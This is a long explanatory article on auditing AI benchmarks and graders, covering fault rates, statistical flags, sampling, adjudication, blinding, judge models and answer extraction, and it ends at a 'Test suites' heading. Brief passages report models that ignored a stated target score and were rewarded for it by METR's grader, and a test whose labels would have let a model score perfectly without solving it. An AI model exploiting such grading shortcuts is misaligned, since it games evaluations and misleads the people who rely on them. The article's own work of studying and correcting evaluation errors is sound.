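Some laboratories still use the older method, although the systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that it is typically not recommended. Two 2026 studies of tests for respiratory viruses handled disagreements between tests differently. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system in 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older one in 31. The researchers changed no results, because the third test had its own limits and was run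 only on the disagreements. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, the researchers took the majority of three tests as the standard and judged both original tests by it. That treats the two tests alike, but it can't catch an error they share, because two matching results are already a majority.

### Fault rates from a targeted search

One-sided selection also misleads people about how faulty a benchmark is. MMLongBench-Doc has 1,082 questions about 135 long PDF documents. In *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*, Zhang (2026) looked for faults among the questions that one document-reading system had answered confidently but got no credit for, which led to 106 corrections. For example, one answer key gave the change in Amazon's allowance for returned goods as 60.3% instead of −60.3%, although the allowance had fallen from 156 to 62. Other keys came from the neighbouring row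 of a table, and ten questions were about a document that the benchmark's makers had mistakenly replaced with a different file.

Dividing 106 by 1,082 gives a fault rate of 9.8%, but this counts every unchecked question as sound. Counting and listing questions make up a third of the revised benchmark, and the audit didn't cover them fully. They include about 95 cases where a capable system disagreed with the key and Zhang couldn't prove the key wrong. Dividing by the number of failures examined would overstate the rate, because questions with wrong keys are overrepresented among a good system's failures. Zhang states that the overall error rate remains unmeasured and that finding it would require a random audit.

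The share of a model's failures that fall on faulty items depends on the model. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and no model happens to match a wrong key. If a strong model fails those 50 and another 50 through its own mistakes, half of its failures are on faulty items. If a weak model fails the same 50 and another 450, the share is 10%. Both shares are higher than the benchmark's fault rate, which is 5%. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so the fault rate it found may also differ from the rate across the whole benchmark.

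Choosing items to inspect from one system's failures can also bias later comparisons that use the revised benchmark. Zhang's corrections restore marks that one system had wrongly lost. If a rival was wrongly failed on other questions, those answer keys may still be faulty, and the revised benchmark could favour the system whose failures guided the search. The revised benchmark includes the original annotation and, for nearly every change, the page or arithmetic that supports it, so anyone comparing the two systems can at least see which keys changed and review the rival's failures too.

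### Flags from response patterns

Statistical flags use the marks of many models to find items that behave oddly. On a sound item, models with high overall scores should pass more often than models with low ones. *Item-total correlation* measures this:

item-total correlation = covariance(mark on the item, total score) / (standard deviation of the marks × standard deviation of the total scores)

Suppose six models have total scores of 90, 85, 80, 60, 55 and 50. On one item they receive the marks 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, which have a correlation of 0.68 with the total scores. On another they receive 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the correlation is −0.57 because the three best models fail while two of the weaker ones pass. A wrong answer key can easily produce this pattern by marking the stronger models' correct answers as wrong.

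Truong and colleagues combine this with two signals that compare items with one another. *Tetrachoric correlation* estimates whether models that pass one item also tend to pass another, treating each pass or fail as a continuous ability cut off at a threshold. The researchers average it over all the other items. The *scalability coefficient* compares the sum of an item's covariances with all the others to what chance would produce.

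If a model's total score captures everything about its ability that matters to the benchmark, its chance of passing an item depends only on that ability and the item's difficulty. Better models then do better on every item, and all three signals should be positive, or at least not negative. But real benchmarks often mix several skills, and an item that needs a skill in which the high scorers are weaker can get a negative correlation even if its key is correct. A flag is therefore a reason to read an item but doesn't by itself justify changing its mark. The method also can't flag an item that every model fails, because a correlation needs some variation in the marks, so it will miss many easy questions with wrong keys.

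Truong and colleagues tested the three signals on 997 GSM8K items, 88 of which human annotators had already judged invalid. The signals found invalid items faster than two simpler rules based on how much the models disagreed. Most of the faults each signal found were near the top of its list, and the three signals missed different faults. The researchers then had experts read flagged items from nine benchmarks and, according to a summary by the Stanford AI Lab, measured how many of the top 50 on each benchmark were faulty. The much-quoted 84% (42 of 50 items) is the highest of the nine results. Fifty random items from the GSM8K set would contain four or five of the known faults.

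The same team had OpenAI's o1 model read the first 100 GSM8K questions with their keys and some sample answers. Of the items it called invalid, 98% were invalid. Human readers judged about 30 of the 100 invalid. Of those, 28 had a grading problem and only one had a wrong key. That fault rate is much higher than 88 in 997. People who read only questions and keys will not see what the grader did with the answers.

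When two models are compared, correcting only the flagged items tends to widen the stronger model's lead, a bias that the flags' precision doesn't show. Item-total correlation flags items that high scorers fail and low scorers pass, so correcting them mostly returns marks to high scorers. It doesn't flag an item where the high scorer gained a mark by matching a wrong key and the low scorer lost one by answering correctly, because those results fit the expected pattern.

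### Flags from other models' answers

Another approach uses the models' answers rather than their marks. If several models choose the same option and it differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to three small models' answers on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the answers their program could read were the same option, and it differed from the key. The share was highest for questions about fine visual detail, at 14.4%, and between 4.4% and 6.8% for mathematics and reasoning.

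Nobody has reviewed the 134 questions by hand, and Degtiarev and colleagues call them candidates. This caution is justified because models that learned from similar data can misread the same picture in the same way. When two of their models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. The method also depends on handling missing answers correctly. An earlier version of the program filled in some of them from the key and found only 12 unanimous conflicts instead of 134.

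If the two models being compared were both among the voters, they gave the same answer on every unanimously flagged item. By the same-answer rule, correcting these items can't change the gap between the two models, although it can improve the benchmark and their individual scores. To find corrections that could change the gap, the checker has to use votes from other models and look for flags inside the disagreement set. Even then, a voter from the same company as model A is more likely to share A's mistakes, and so to flag the items where A and the key differ.

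Language models can also review the labels. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) used an ensemble of language models to flag possible errors in four datasets that test whether a text is factually consistent with its source, and in a set of ratings of summaries. They found a substantial number of label errors, and correcting these significantly raised the models' reported performance. The selection alone should produce some rise. As in discrepant analysis, the flagged items are those where language models disagree with the labels, so other language models will gain from corrections more often than they lose. Whether one model gains more than another depends on how often each agrees with the ensemble.

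### Sampling where the models differ

When the disagreement set is too large to read, a checker can draw a random sample from it. The original gap is already known exactly, so the sample only has to estimate how much correction changes it. For each sampled item the checker records the change in A's lead, which is anything from −2 to +2. The average change, multiplied by the size of the disagreement set, estimates the total change:

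estimated corrected lead = original lead + (size of disagreement set × average change per sampled item)

Suppose the checker of the 500-item benchmark can inspect only 30 items. The standard error of the corrected lead is about 10 items if those 30 come from the disagreement set, but about 29 if they come from the whole benchmark, because then only five or six of them will be items on which the models differ.

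Neither is good enough to confirm or rule out a lead of eight, and with only 90 items, it makes sense to read them all. Sampling is useful on a large benchmark. If two models differ on 3,000 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions and marking errors are as common as in the example, checking a sample of 300 of those disagreements estimates the corrected gap with a standard error of about one percentage point.

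*Active comparison*, which Sawade and colleagues introduced in *Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (2012), gives some items a higher chance of selection than others. *All models are wrong, some are useful* (2024) describes the method as choosing, for a fixed number of labels, the sampling probabilities that give a statistical test the best chance of detecting a difference between two models. When the models are compared on accuracy, most of the labels go to items on which they disagree, with more going to those whose outcome is harder to predict.

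When items have different chances of being selected, an item with twice the chance of another should count half as much in the average. Otherwise the result will be biased toward the kinds of items the checker preferred to inspect. *Active Testing* (2021) argues that this selection bias is far more harmful when the data is used to test a model than when it is used to train one. Checkers can only apply these weights if they know each item's chance of selection, and they don't know it if they simply pick the interesting cases.

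Later work mostly aims to find the best of many models. *All models are wrong, some are useful* extends active comparison to every pair in a collection. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), an algorithm chooses one item at a time for a human expert to label and, after each label, reports which model currently looks best. Such methods can save many labels, but they are designed to identify the best model, which takes less information than measuring how much better it is. The 2025 method also assumes that each item belongs to one of a fixed list of classes and that the expert's label is correct. The second assumption often fails for disputed benchmark items.

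The number of labels needed also depends on the score. With the confidence-based score that Kuboyama studied, in 96 of 108 comparisons, reading 20% of the labels could not have settled the choice between the two models. Even someone who knew all the labels in advance and picked the most useful ones would have needed 56% to 57% of them on average.

For plain accuracy, a checker can use flags without biasing the result if the flags decide only the reading order. The checker reads the most suspicious disagreements first and continues until too few items remain unread to overturn the lead. Stopping earlier, when the result looks convincing, reintroduces the bias of the flags.

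## Judging a disputed item

For each item read, the checker must give both models' answers a verdict of right, wrong or impossible to decide. *Adjudication* means reaching these verdicts by a procedure written down in advance. A few wrong verdicts can distort the comparison as much as the faults in the benchmark. In the 500-item example, correction turned A's lead of ten into a lead of eight for B. If the reviewers had wrongly moved the mark from A to B on only five of the 90 items, A would really be ahead by two.

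### Writing the rules first

The rules for ambiguous items are the most important ones to set beforehand. Suppose A leads by six items, and the reviewers find 12 discordant items with two defensible readings. The key follows A's reading on nine of them and B's on three. If the reviewers keep the key, A still leads by six. If they accept both readings or drop the 12 items, the models tie. Either policy is reasonable, so a reviewer who chooses one after seeing the count can decide whether A leads.

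SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public coding tasks with written instructions and hidden tests, has many such items. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a scan of the applications on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, the instructions tell it to use the name of the application's folder. Two of the agents in the study did so and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepts only "Sample". Dan and colleagues required the instructions to state any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, so they blamed the task and rewrote its instructions. A reviewer who expected a good programmer to infer such details from the surrounding code might have blamed the agents.

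The judging rules should be dated. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (Kwon, 2026) compared AI code reviewers by judging whether their claims about programs were true. Kwon later found that, for one of the tools, the final version of the rules dated from four minutes after judging began, when seven of the eight batches already had verdicts. The earlier versions are lost. There is no evidence that the rules were changed to suit the results, but Kwon can't rule it out and doesn't claim that the rules came before the verdicts.

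Grading criteria also have to be specific. In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, a programmer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the same coding solutions ten times. Its verdicts differed from the official ones 32% of the time on how "tasteful" a solution was compared with a reference, and 3% of the time on the task's own list of requirements.

### Hiding which model wrote which answer

Somebody other than the reviewers should remove the model names and randomize the order of the two answers for each item. A reviewer who knows which answer came from the more admired model may look harder for a reading that makes it correct. The reviewers shouldn't see the original marks either, because these reveal which answer matches the key.

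Removing names may not be enough to hide which model wrote an answer. Kwon prepared a test in which a model had to tell true claims about code from altered ones, then noticed that true and altered claims alternated and that their labels began with different letters. A model could have scored perfectly by reading the labels, so Kwon rebuilt the test with meaningless labels in random order. Writing style can also give a model away, and there is no good way to remove it from an essay. Asking reviewers afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer will at least show whether the hiding worked.

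### Answering before looking

Reviewers should work out their own answer before they see the models' answers or the key. Otherwise they only have to decide whether someone else's answer looks acceptable, which is easier and less strict.

*Entity linking* means finding the names in a text and matching each to an entry in a reference work such as Wikipedia. The right match is often debatable. For example, "Japan" in a football report could mean the country or its national team. In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2022) compared the original human labels in eight widely used datasets with those of two leading models of the time. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to check documents with one of these sets of labels already filled in. A worker could accept a label, change the link or remove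 it.

The standard scoring method requires an exact match with the original labels. Both models scored far higher when the workers judged their labels instead. The workers accepted the models' labels about as often as the original ones, and in many cases more often.

Part of that rise is deserved, because exact matching rejects some reasonable labels. But the workers never had to produce a label themselves, and a plausible label is easy to approve. We can't distinguish better labels from lenient checking in this experiment, because no second group of workers labelled the same documents without seeing an answer. Ding and colleagues also found that workers disagreed substantially about what was good enough to accept. They assigned the work at random, which spreads lenient workers evenly over the models but doesn't make those workers stricter. In a benchmark check where reviewers see only one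 model's failed answers, any leniency helps only that model.

It is safer for the reviewer to read the question, write down their own answer, and then read both models' answers in random order. They should see the answer key last because they are most likely to defer to it. On open tasks, where many answers can be right, the reviewer can instead start by writing down what a correct answer must do.

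Dan and colleagues applied the same idea to code. They rewrote a task's instructions and gave the new version to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the new version only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

Seeing the reference solution can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are, because they may agree more often without being right more often. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) had two language models judge 138 coding tasks with and without the reference solution. Seeing the solution raised the models' agreement from 0.78 to 0.87 on Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement). Their accuracy changed by no more than a few tasks, too little to distinguish from chance.

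### Using two reviewers and recording reasons

A single reviewer's verdicts don't show whether an item is faulty or the reviewer was careless. Having two people review each item separately at least gives a disagreement rate. When they disagree, a third person who knows the subject well should decide, also without knowing which model the decision favors. If the two instead talk until they agree, the more confident one may win. Some items will remain undecidable, and forcing a verdict on them makes the corrected gap between the models look more certain than it is.

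Extra reviewers don't help with faults that all of them overlook. Three experts independently reviewed every problem for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI later found faulty tests in it.

Each verdict also needs a written reason. Dan and colleagues employed 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that earlier checks had flagged. For each complaint, the engineers recorded whether it was correct, partly correct or wrong, and cited the file and line. They rejected the complaints about 45 tasks, mostly claims that the instructions gave away the solution. Recorded reasons let an outsider tell these false alarms from real faults and reopen one verdict without redoing the work.

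The engineers took about two hours per task. At that pace, two reviewers who each judged all 90 coding items in a disagreement set would need about 360 hours in total.

### Six error rates for SWE-Bench Pro

Several groups have audited SWE-Bench Pro and reported very different error rates. OpenAI published the best-known audit in July 2026. OpenAI used an automated filter to check the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks. The filter flagged 286, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways.

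In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests, read the rest of the project's code and study how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They judged it from the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis, and escalated disagreements and doubtful cases. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

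The two reviews often differed on what was wrong with a task. The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' in 74% of the categories the agents flagged, and the engineers were more likely to find several faults in one task.

The engineers' total also depends on how OpenAI combined five opinions. "Not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, so using the most common label would apparently have made the total 286, or 39%. Neither total includes faults that the filter missed, because the engineers and agents didn't examine the other 445 tasks. The engineers also saw only suspicious tasks, which may have made them more likely to find fault. Including some sound tasks would have shown how often they found fault with those.

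Datacurve, which makes the competing benchmark DeepSWE, checked marks on individual answers. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge every answer. A commenter on the forum LessWrong reported a full audit of SWE-Bench Pro that looked for tasks no model could fairly solve. Aggarwal and Hu had their two language models read all 731 tasks, and Dan and colleagues repaired or removed tasks across the whole set.

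| Audit | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | Flagged tasks judged broken | 27.4% of tasks |
| OpenAI, engineers | Flagged tasks judged broken | 34.1% of tasks |
| Datacurve | Wrong marks on answers | 24% of correct answers failed, 8.5% of incorrect answers passed |
| LessWrong commenter | Tasks that are unsolvable as written | 15% to 24% of tasks |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that would reject some reasonable solution | 35% of tasks |
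| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 66% of tasks |

Most of this spread could come from what each group counted. Dan and colleagues sorted their 480 repaired or removed tasks by main fault, which allows a recount under narrower definitions. In 156 tasks (21%), the tests demand something the instructions leave out or contradict, which is within the commenter's range. Adding the tasks with inadequate tests gives 190 (26%), close to the OpenAI agents' result. Adding those whose instructions give away part of the solution gives 212 (29%).

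Most of the remaining 268 tasks had problems in the grading setup, such as scripts that ran a whole project's tests when only a few counted. Fifteen had instructions that the team reworded without fixing any defect. Because each task counts only under its main fault, the narrower totals are probably a little low. Two audits with similar totals may also have flagged different tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu's 35% is much higher than 21% for roughly the same kind of fault. They told their models to fault any test that would reject even one reasonable solution, including when most programmers would have made the choice the test expects. Their models also couldn't see the rest of the project's code, which OpenAI's agents could use to dismiss ambiguities that nearby code resolves.

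Datacurve's percentages are shares of answers, so they aren't directly comparable with a share of tasks. Because each task contributed 30 answers, one task whose tests reject every correct solution could add three points or more to the 24%.

Some faults are beyond dispute, such as one described by another writer on LessWrong, who checked 100 random tasks with Claude's help. The original project had a bug that made a test for "is not one of" behave exactly like "is one of". The hidden tests require the buggy behaviour, so a correct program fails. The same writer found many tasks whose tests barely checked the required behaviour. An audit limited to unsolvable tasks would miss these, although they let incorrect programs pass.

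The auditors also have their own interests. OpenAI sells models that people compare on this benchmark. Scale AI, where most of Dan's team work, made the benchmark and now offers the repaired version. A long list of repairs makes that version look thorough. Aggarwal and Hu, at Purdue University, were testing their own detection method. The LessWrong commenter had reported the problems to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

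Datacurve's interest is the most direct, because the same audit found that DeepSWE wrongly passed only 0.3% of incorrect answers and wrongly failed 1.1% of correct ones. *TestJack* (2026) reports that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks have underspecified instructions. Both findings can be true, since unclear instructions cause no wrong marks if the tests don't check the unclear part. In one of the 29 tasks, the official tests check only a case where both readings of the instructions give the same result.

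### Error rates for Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has drawn similar disagreement. Outside reviews reported wrong keys and ambiguous questions, and *HLE-Verified* later checked all 2,500 items. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. In-house experts then decided which items to accept unchanged. For other items that seemed repairable, two expert teams separately proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between these or combined them.

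The team accepted 668 items (27%) as released, revised 1,143 (46%) and left 689 (28%) undecided. The benchmark's fault rate is therefore 46% if only the revised items count as faulty, or 73% if the undecided items count too.

Neither the number of revised items nor the number of undecided items is a good estimate of how many marks are wrong. The 1,143 revised items include some where only the worked solution was faulty, which graders normally don't use. The undecided group includes questions outside the team's expertise. The team made repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a good history question could end up undecided because nobody could confirm it.

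The physicists' earlier result for the physics part isn't comparable with either rate, because they read only GPT-5.6-Sol's apparent failures.

Some of the verdicts are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model should accept a draft if both models are identical. The original key gave a rate below 100%, because real hardware introduces small numerical differences between the models. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate. Another team could have kept the key, or called the question ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether theory or practice is meant. If two models gave different answers, their marks would depend on which of these decisions was made.

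The reviewers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained between eight and nine points from the revision, about average for the models compared, so its overall gain shows no sign of favouritism.

### Language models as reviewers

Language models now do much of the searching in these audits because they can read every item at little cost. Dan and colleagues had a model read the instructions, tests and reference solutions, which led to 161 flagged tasks. They also had a model read failed attempts by strong agents, and it flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new. Some faults became visible only when a capable agent wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

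Aggarwal and Hu measured the accuracy of AI reviewers on 206 tasks that earlier evidence had marked as clearly faulty or clearly sound. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 94% of the faulty tasks but also 18% of the sound ones. When a task counted as flagged only if Claude Opus 5.5 flagged it too, these figures fell to 89% and 4%.

False alarms can greatly inflate the reported fault rate when most items are sound. Suppose 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks are faulty. At those rates, GPT-6.1 Sol alone would flag 94 faulty tasks and 162 sound ones, so an auditor who counted flags would report a fault rate of 26% instead of 10%. The two models together would flag 89 faulty tasks and 36 sound ones, for a reported rate of 12.5%. The models' error rates may well be higher on disputed items, which are harder than the clear cases in this test.

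A model can also flag a faulty item for the wrong reason. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* uses faults that benchmark makers had already acknowledged. An agent built on GPT-5.4 identified the actual fault in 35% to 60% of cases. Counting every flag on a faulty item as a success overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. A wrong diagnosis does little to help correct the score gap between two models, because it may not show which model should get credit for the item.

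Running code can settle some of these claims. In *Veritas* (2026), one model looks for faults in the programs that grade agents' work, and a second tries to refute each finding. A fault counts as confirmed only when an actual answer has been run through the grader and received the wrong mark. This works best for weak tests, where one bad answer that passes is enough to prove the fault. If an answer fails, someone still has to decide whether it was correct.

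Reviewing models may also make the same mistakes as the models under test. If the reviewer makes the same mistake as model A, it will reject the correct answer in the key and mark A's wrong answer as right. A second reviewer from another company helps only if it doesn't make that mistake too. A model in the comparison, or a closely related model, shouldn't make the final decision on any item.

Checkers often try to reassure readers by rechecking a small sample of verdicts. Kwon had a second model rejudge 40 of the first model's verdicts, and it agreed with all 40. If the true disagreement rate is *d*, the chance of 40 agreements in a row is

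(1 − *d*)<sup>40</sup>

This equals 5% when *d* is 7.2%, so a recheck with no disagreements is compatible with a disagreement rate of about 7% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about six of the 90 items in the 500-item example would have disputed verdicts, and five could be enough to reverse B's lead. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 agreements with no disagreements.

Kwon points out two further limits. The second judge was also a model, so both judges may have made the same mistakes. And in 32 of the 40 verdicts, the first model had accepted a claim as true, so the recheck gave little evidence about its rejections. A better sample would include both acceptances and rejections for both of the models being compared.

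Planting items with known answers can reveal mistakes that two reviewers share. Kwon altered 12 true claims to make them false and mixed them with 12 that were still true. The first model rejected all 12 false claims, accepted 11 of the true ones, and left the other undecided. By the same formula, the model could still miss more than a fifth of such false claims, even though it caught all 12 here.

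## Checking the automatic grader

A clear question with a correct answer key can still lead to a wrong mark. The grader has to find the answer in the model's output and compare it with the key, and it can get either step wrong. Someone who reads only the questions and keys will miss these errors. The physicists who checked PHYBench, for example, traced 40 of GPT-5.6-Sol's 56 apparent failures to the grader.

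CORE-Bench, which asks agents to rerun the code of published scientific papers and report the results, had several faults of this kind. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* mentions that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's makers, explains how some of the errors arose. They had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When the results were identical, the range was a single value, and the grader failed answers that differed from it by a tiny rounding error.

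The makers regraded Claude Opus 4.5's answers to eight affected tasks by hand and dropped a ninth task, whose data was no longer online. The model's score rose from 78% to 95%. (Anthropic reports a rise from 42% to 95%, but the first 36 points came from running the model in different software.) The makers describe no similar check of other models' answers, so comparing the 95% with those models' scores would repeat the mistake of reading only one model's failures.

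Nobody had noticed these faults because the best agents scored only about 20% when the benchmark was new. Opus 4.5 often solved tasks in correct but unexpected ways, and the grader marked those solutions as failures. When only capable agents trigger a fault, it lowers the stronger model's score more than the weaker model's.

A grader can also penalize models for following instructions. Anthropic describes tasks from METR, a research group that tests AI agents, in which the instructions set a target score but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions, including Claude, did worse than models that ignored the target.

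When reading an output, it helps to separate what the model answered from whether the answer is right. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, did this for multiple-choice questions about images. Their readers saw the question, the options and the full response, but not the answer key or the marks, and recorded which option the model had chosen, if any. Two people independently labelled 40 responses and agreed on 38. A checker can find answers the grader misread by comparing such labels with what the grader recorded.

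### Answer extraction and string match

The simplest graders search the output for an answer and compare it with the key. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used one for the mathematics part of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which has 1,324 difficult problems. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes how the company replaced this grader and rescored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. The old grader worked in three steps and lost correct answers at each one:

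| Step | What the old grader did | Correct answers it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | Looked for a sentence beginning "Final answer is" | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box |
| Convert it | Turned the text into a mathematical expression | Many intervals and matrices; "100%" |
| Compare it | Checked the expression against the key | 0.333333 for 1/3; "k = 1" for 1 |

The new grader, Math-Verify, credited models with 61 more correct answers on average, which raised their scores by 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because they usually put their answers in a box that the old grader couldn't read. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, with models derived from Qwen just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which also counts other benchmarks,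 the top four stayed the same, but some models rose 200 places or more.

Hugging Face gives examples of the repairs but doesn't report that anyone checked a sample of the changed marks. In one example, the model's boxed answer is 41, but Math-Verify's reading is given as 4. That may be a typo, but a new grader needs checking too.

Whether the old grader was wrong to fail these answers depends on what the leaderboard was meant to measure. Months earlier, the user SandInTheDunes had asked about the model's low mathematics score in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model gave good answers but didn't copy the format of the worked examples in the prompt. They said they penalised this on purpose because users need models that can follow examples. When ChuckMcSneed raised the same issue in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*,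 the staff said they were considering a looser rule that focused on mathematical ability. Either rule is defensible, but a claim that one model is better at mathematics should be based on the looser one.

A grader also needs a rule for responses where it finds no answer. MMAD, a benchmark on industrial inspection, includes questions about whether a part is defective. One model replied, "The object is a nail." The official grader picked the option with the most similar spelling, which was "Yes", and marked the response correct.

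Hasan and Lwowski ran the official graders of eight benchmarks on the saved outputs of five small open models. On MMAD, they compared the spelling rule with one that fails any response without a readable option letter. Under the stricter rule, Pixtral-12B fell from 65.6% to 44.4% and Llama-3.2-11B from 74.1% to 52.2%. The other three models always gave a letter, so their scores didn't change. The gap between either of the first two models and any of the other three therefore changed by 21 or 22 points, although no output had changed.

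Neither rule was accurate. The models had chosen an option in only 23% of 110 of the unreadable responses, but the spelling rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. The stricter rule failed the 17% that gave the right answer in words, such as "No." Hasan and Lwowski found that the choice between such rules did not robustly change the order of the models, and the strongest model stayed first.

The ranking of models is less reliable when the grader extracts answers incorrectly. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the official grader accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." When it can't read an answer, it picks an option at random. Accepting both forms and marking any still-unreadable answers wrong raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3% and moved it from last to fourth of the five models.

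Even a model that always gives a letter can be misgraded. MMAD comes with thirteen scoring scripts. Eleven keep the last option letter they find, and two keep the first. A model that reasons at length tends to repeat the list of options before answering, so the first letter may not be its answer. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, one such model, scored 78.4% when the last letter was kept and 68.9% when the first was kept.

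### Judge models

A judge model checks whether the response and the answer key mean the same thing. It can handle unfamiliar wording, but on hard mathematics it may be unable to determine whether two formulas are equal.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied automatic graders' errors on Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. They first cleaned the questions so that faulty ones wouldn't obscure these errors. They repaired the formatting, and a mathematician then read all the problems twice to check whether each could be solved and marked. The team edited 647 problems, adding missing figures or information where they could find them.

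They also tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for a judge that compares final answers. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 54 asked for an estimate, 61 involved an image, and 25 could not be repaired. Some problems were in more than one group. On 28 of the image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it lacked the information to answer, and the judges marked nearly all of those replies wrong.

That left 4,181 problems in the cleaned set. Five leading models of late 2025 answered them. Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained for grading, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini both graded their answers.

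| Model | Score under Omni-Judge | Place | Score under GPT-5 mini | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 1 | 86.87% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 2 | 84.53% | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 3 | 89.93% | 1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 4 | 82.95% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 5 | 79.29% | 5 |

Kimi led Gemini by about 150 problems when Omni-Judge graded the answers and trailed it by about 130 when GPT-5 mini did. Gemini's score rose 6.5 points with the change of judge, while Kimi's rose almost not at all. GPT-5 gained only about one point, so there is no sign that GPT-5 mini favoured the model from its own company.

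The judges differed most on hard problems. Gemini scored 3.3 points lower under Omni-Judge than under GPT-5 mini on the easiest quarter of the problems, and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. Kimi scored 3.9 points higher under Omni-Judge on the hardest quarter, so the choice of judge changed the gap between the two models by almost 16 points on the problems that should separate strong models best.

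To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. In 14 cases the question or key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 where the key had 1/2 + √93/6.

The 96.4% is a share of the answers on which the two judges disagreed. The mathematicians did not check the other 92% or so of GPT-5's answers, on which the judges agreed. The sample suggests that Omni-Judge was wrong on roughly 7% of all of GPT-5's answers, plus any that both judges got wrong.

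Most of the changes to GPT-5's marks also cancel out in its total score. Its two scores differ by only about 44 problems, so roughly 190 of the 338 changed marks went in its favour and 150 against it. Nobody checked a sample of answers from Gemini and Kimi, the models whose order changed. Omni-Judge's trouble with equal expressions makes the order from GPT-5 mini's grading more believable, but settling it would take the same check on Gemini's and Kimi's answers.

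The better judge can also do worse when the key is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly gave an infinite family. For example, 9 and 2 aren't in the key, but 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 divides 9² + 2² = 85. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it correct, but for the wrong reasons.

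The choice of judge often matters much less than this. *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about text-rich images, compares three judges on the same answers from four models. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 raised every score by between 0.95 and 1.48 points, so the gap between any two models changed by at most about half a point. Replacing it with the smaller Qwen3.8-27B lowered the scores by between 0.03 and 2.41 points, enough to change a gap by more than two points. The models ranked in the same order under all three judges. In image generation, *KnowVis* (2026) reports that correcting a judge's errors on a small sample moved no model by more than one place in the ranking.

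An automatic judge can favour a style of answer even when the questions are easy to mark. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) compares two memory systems for AI agents. The judge had marked only one system right on 142 questions, and a researcher re-marked 141 of them without knowing which system had written which answer. Both answers were right on 17 questions and both were wrong on 18, so about a quarter of the apparent differences disappeared. The judge had been too generous to one system's short answers and too strict with the other's lists, and human marking widened the gap between the systems.

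### Test suites

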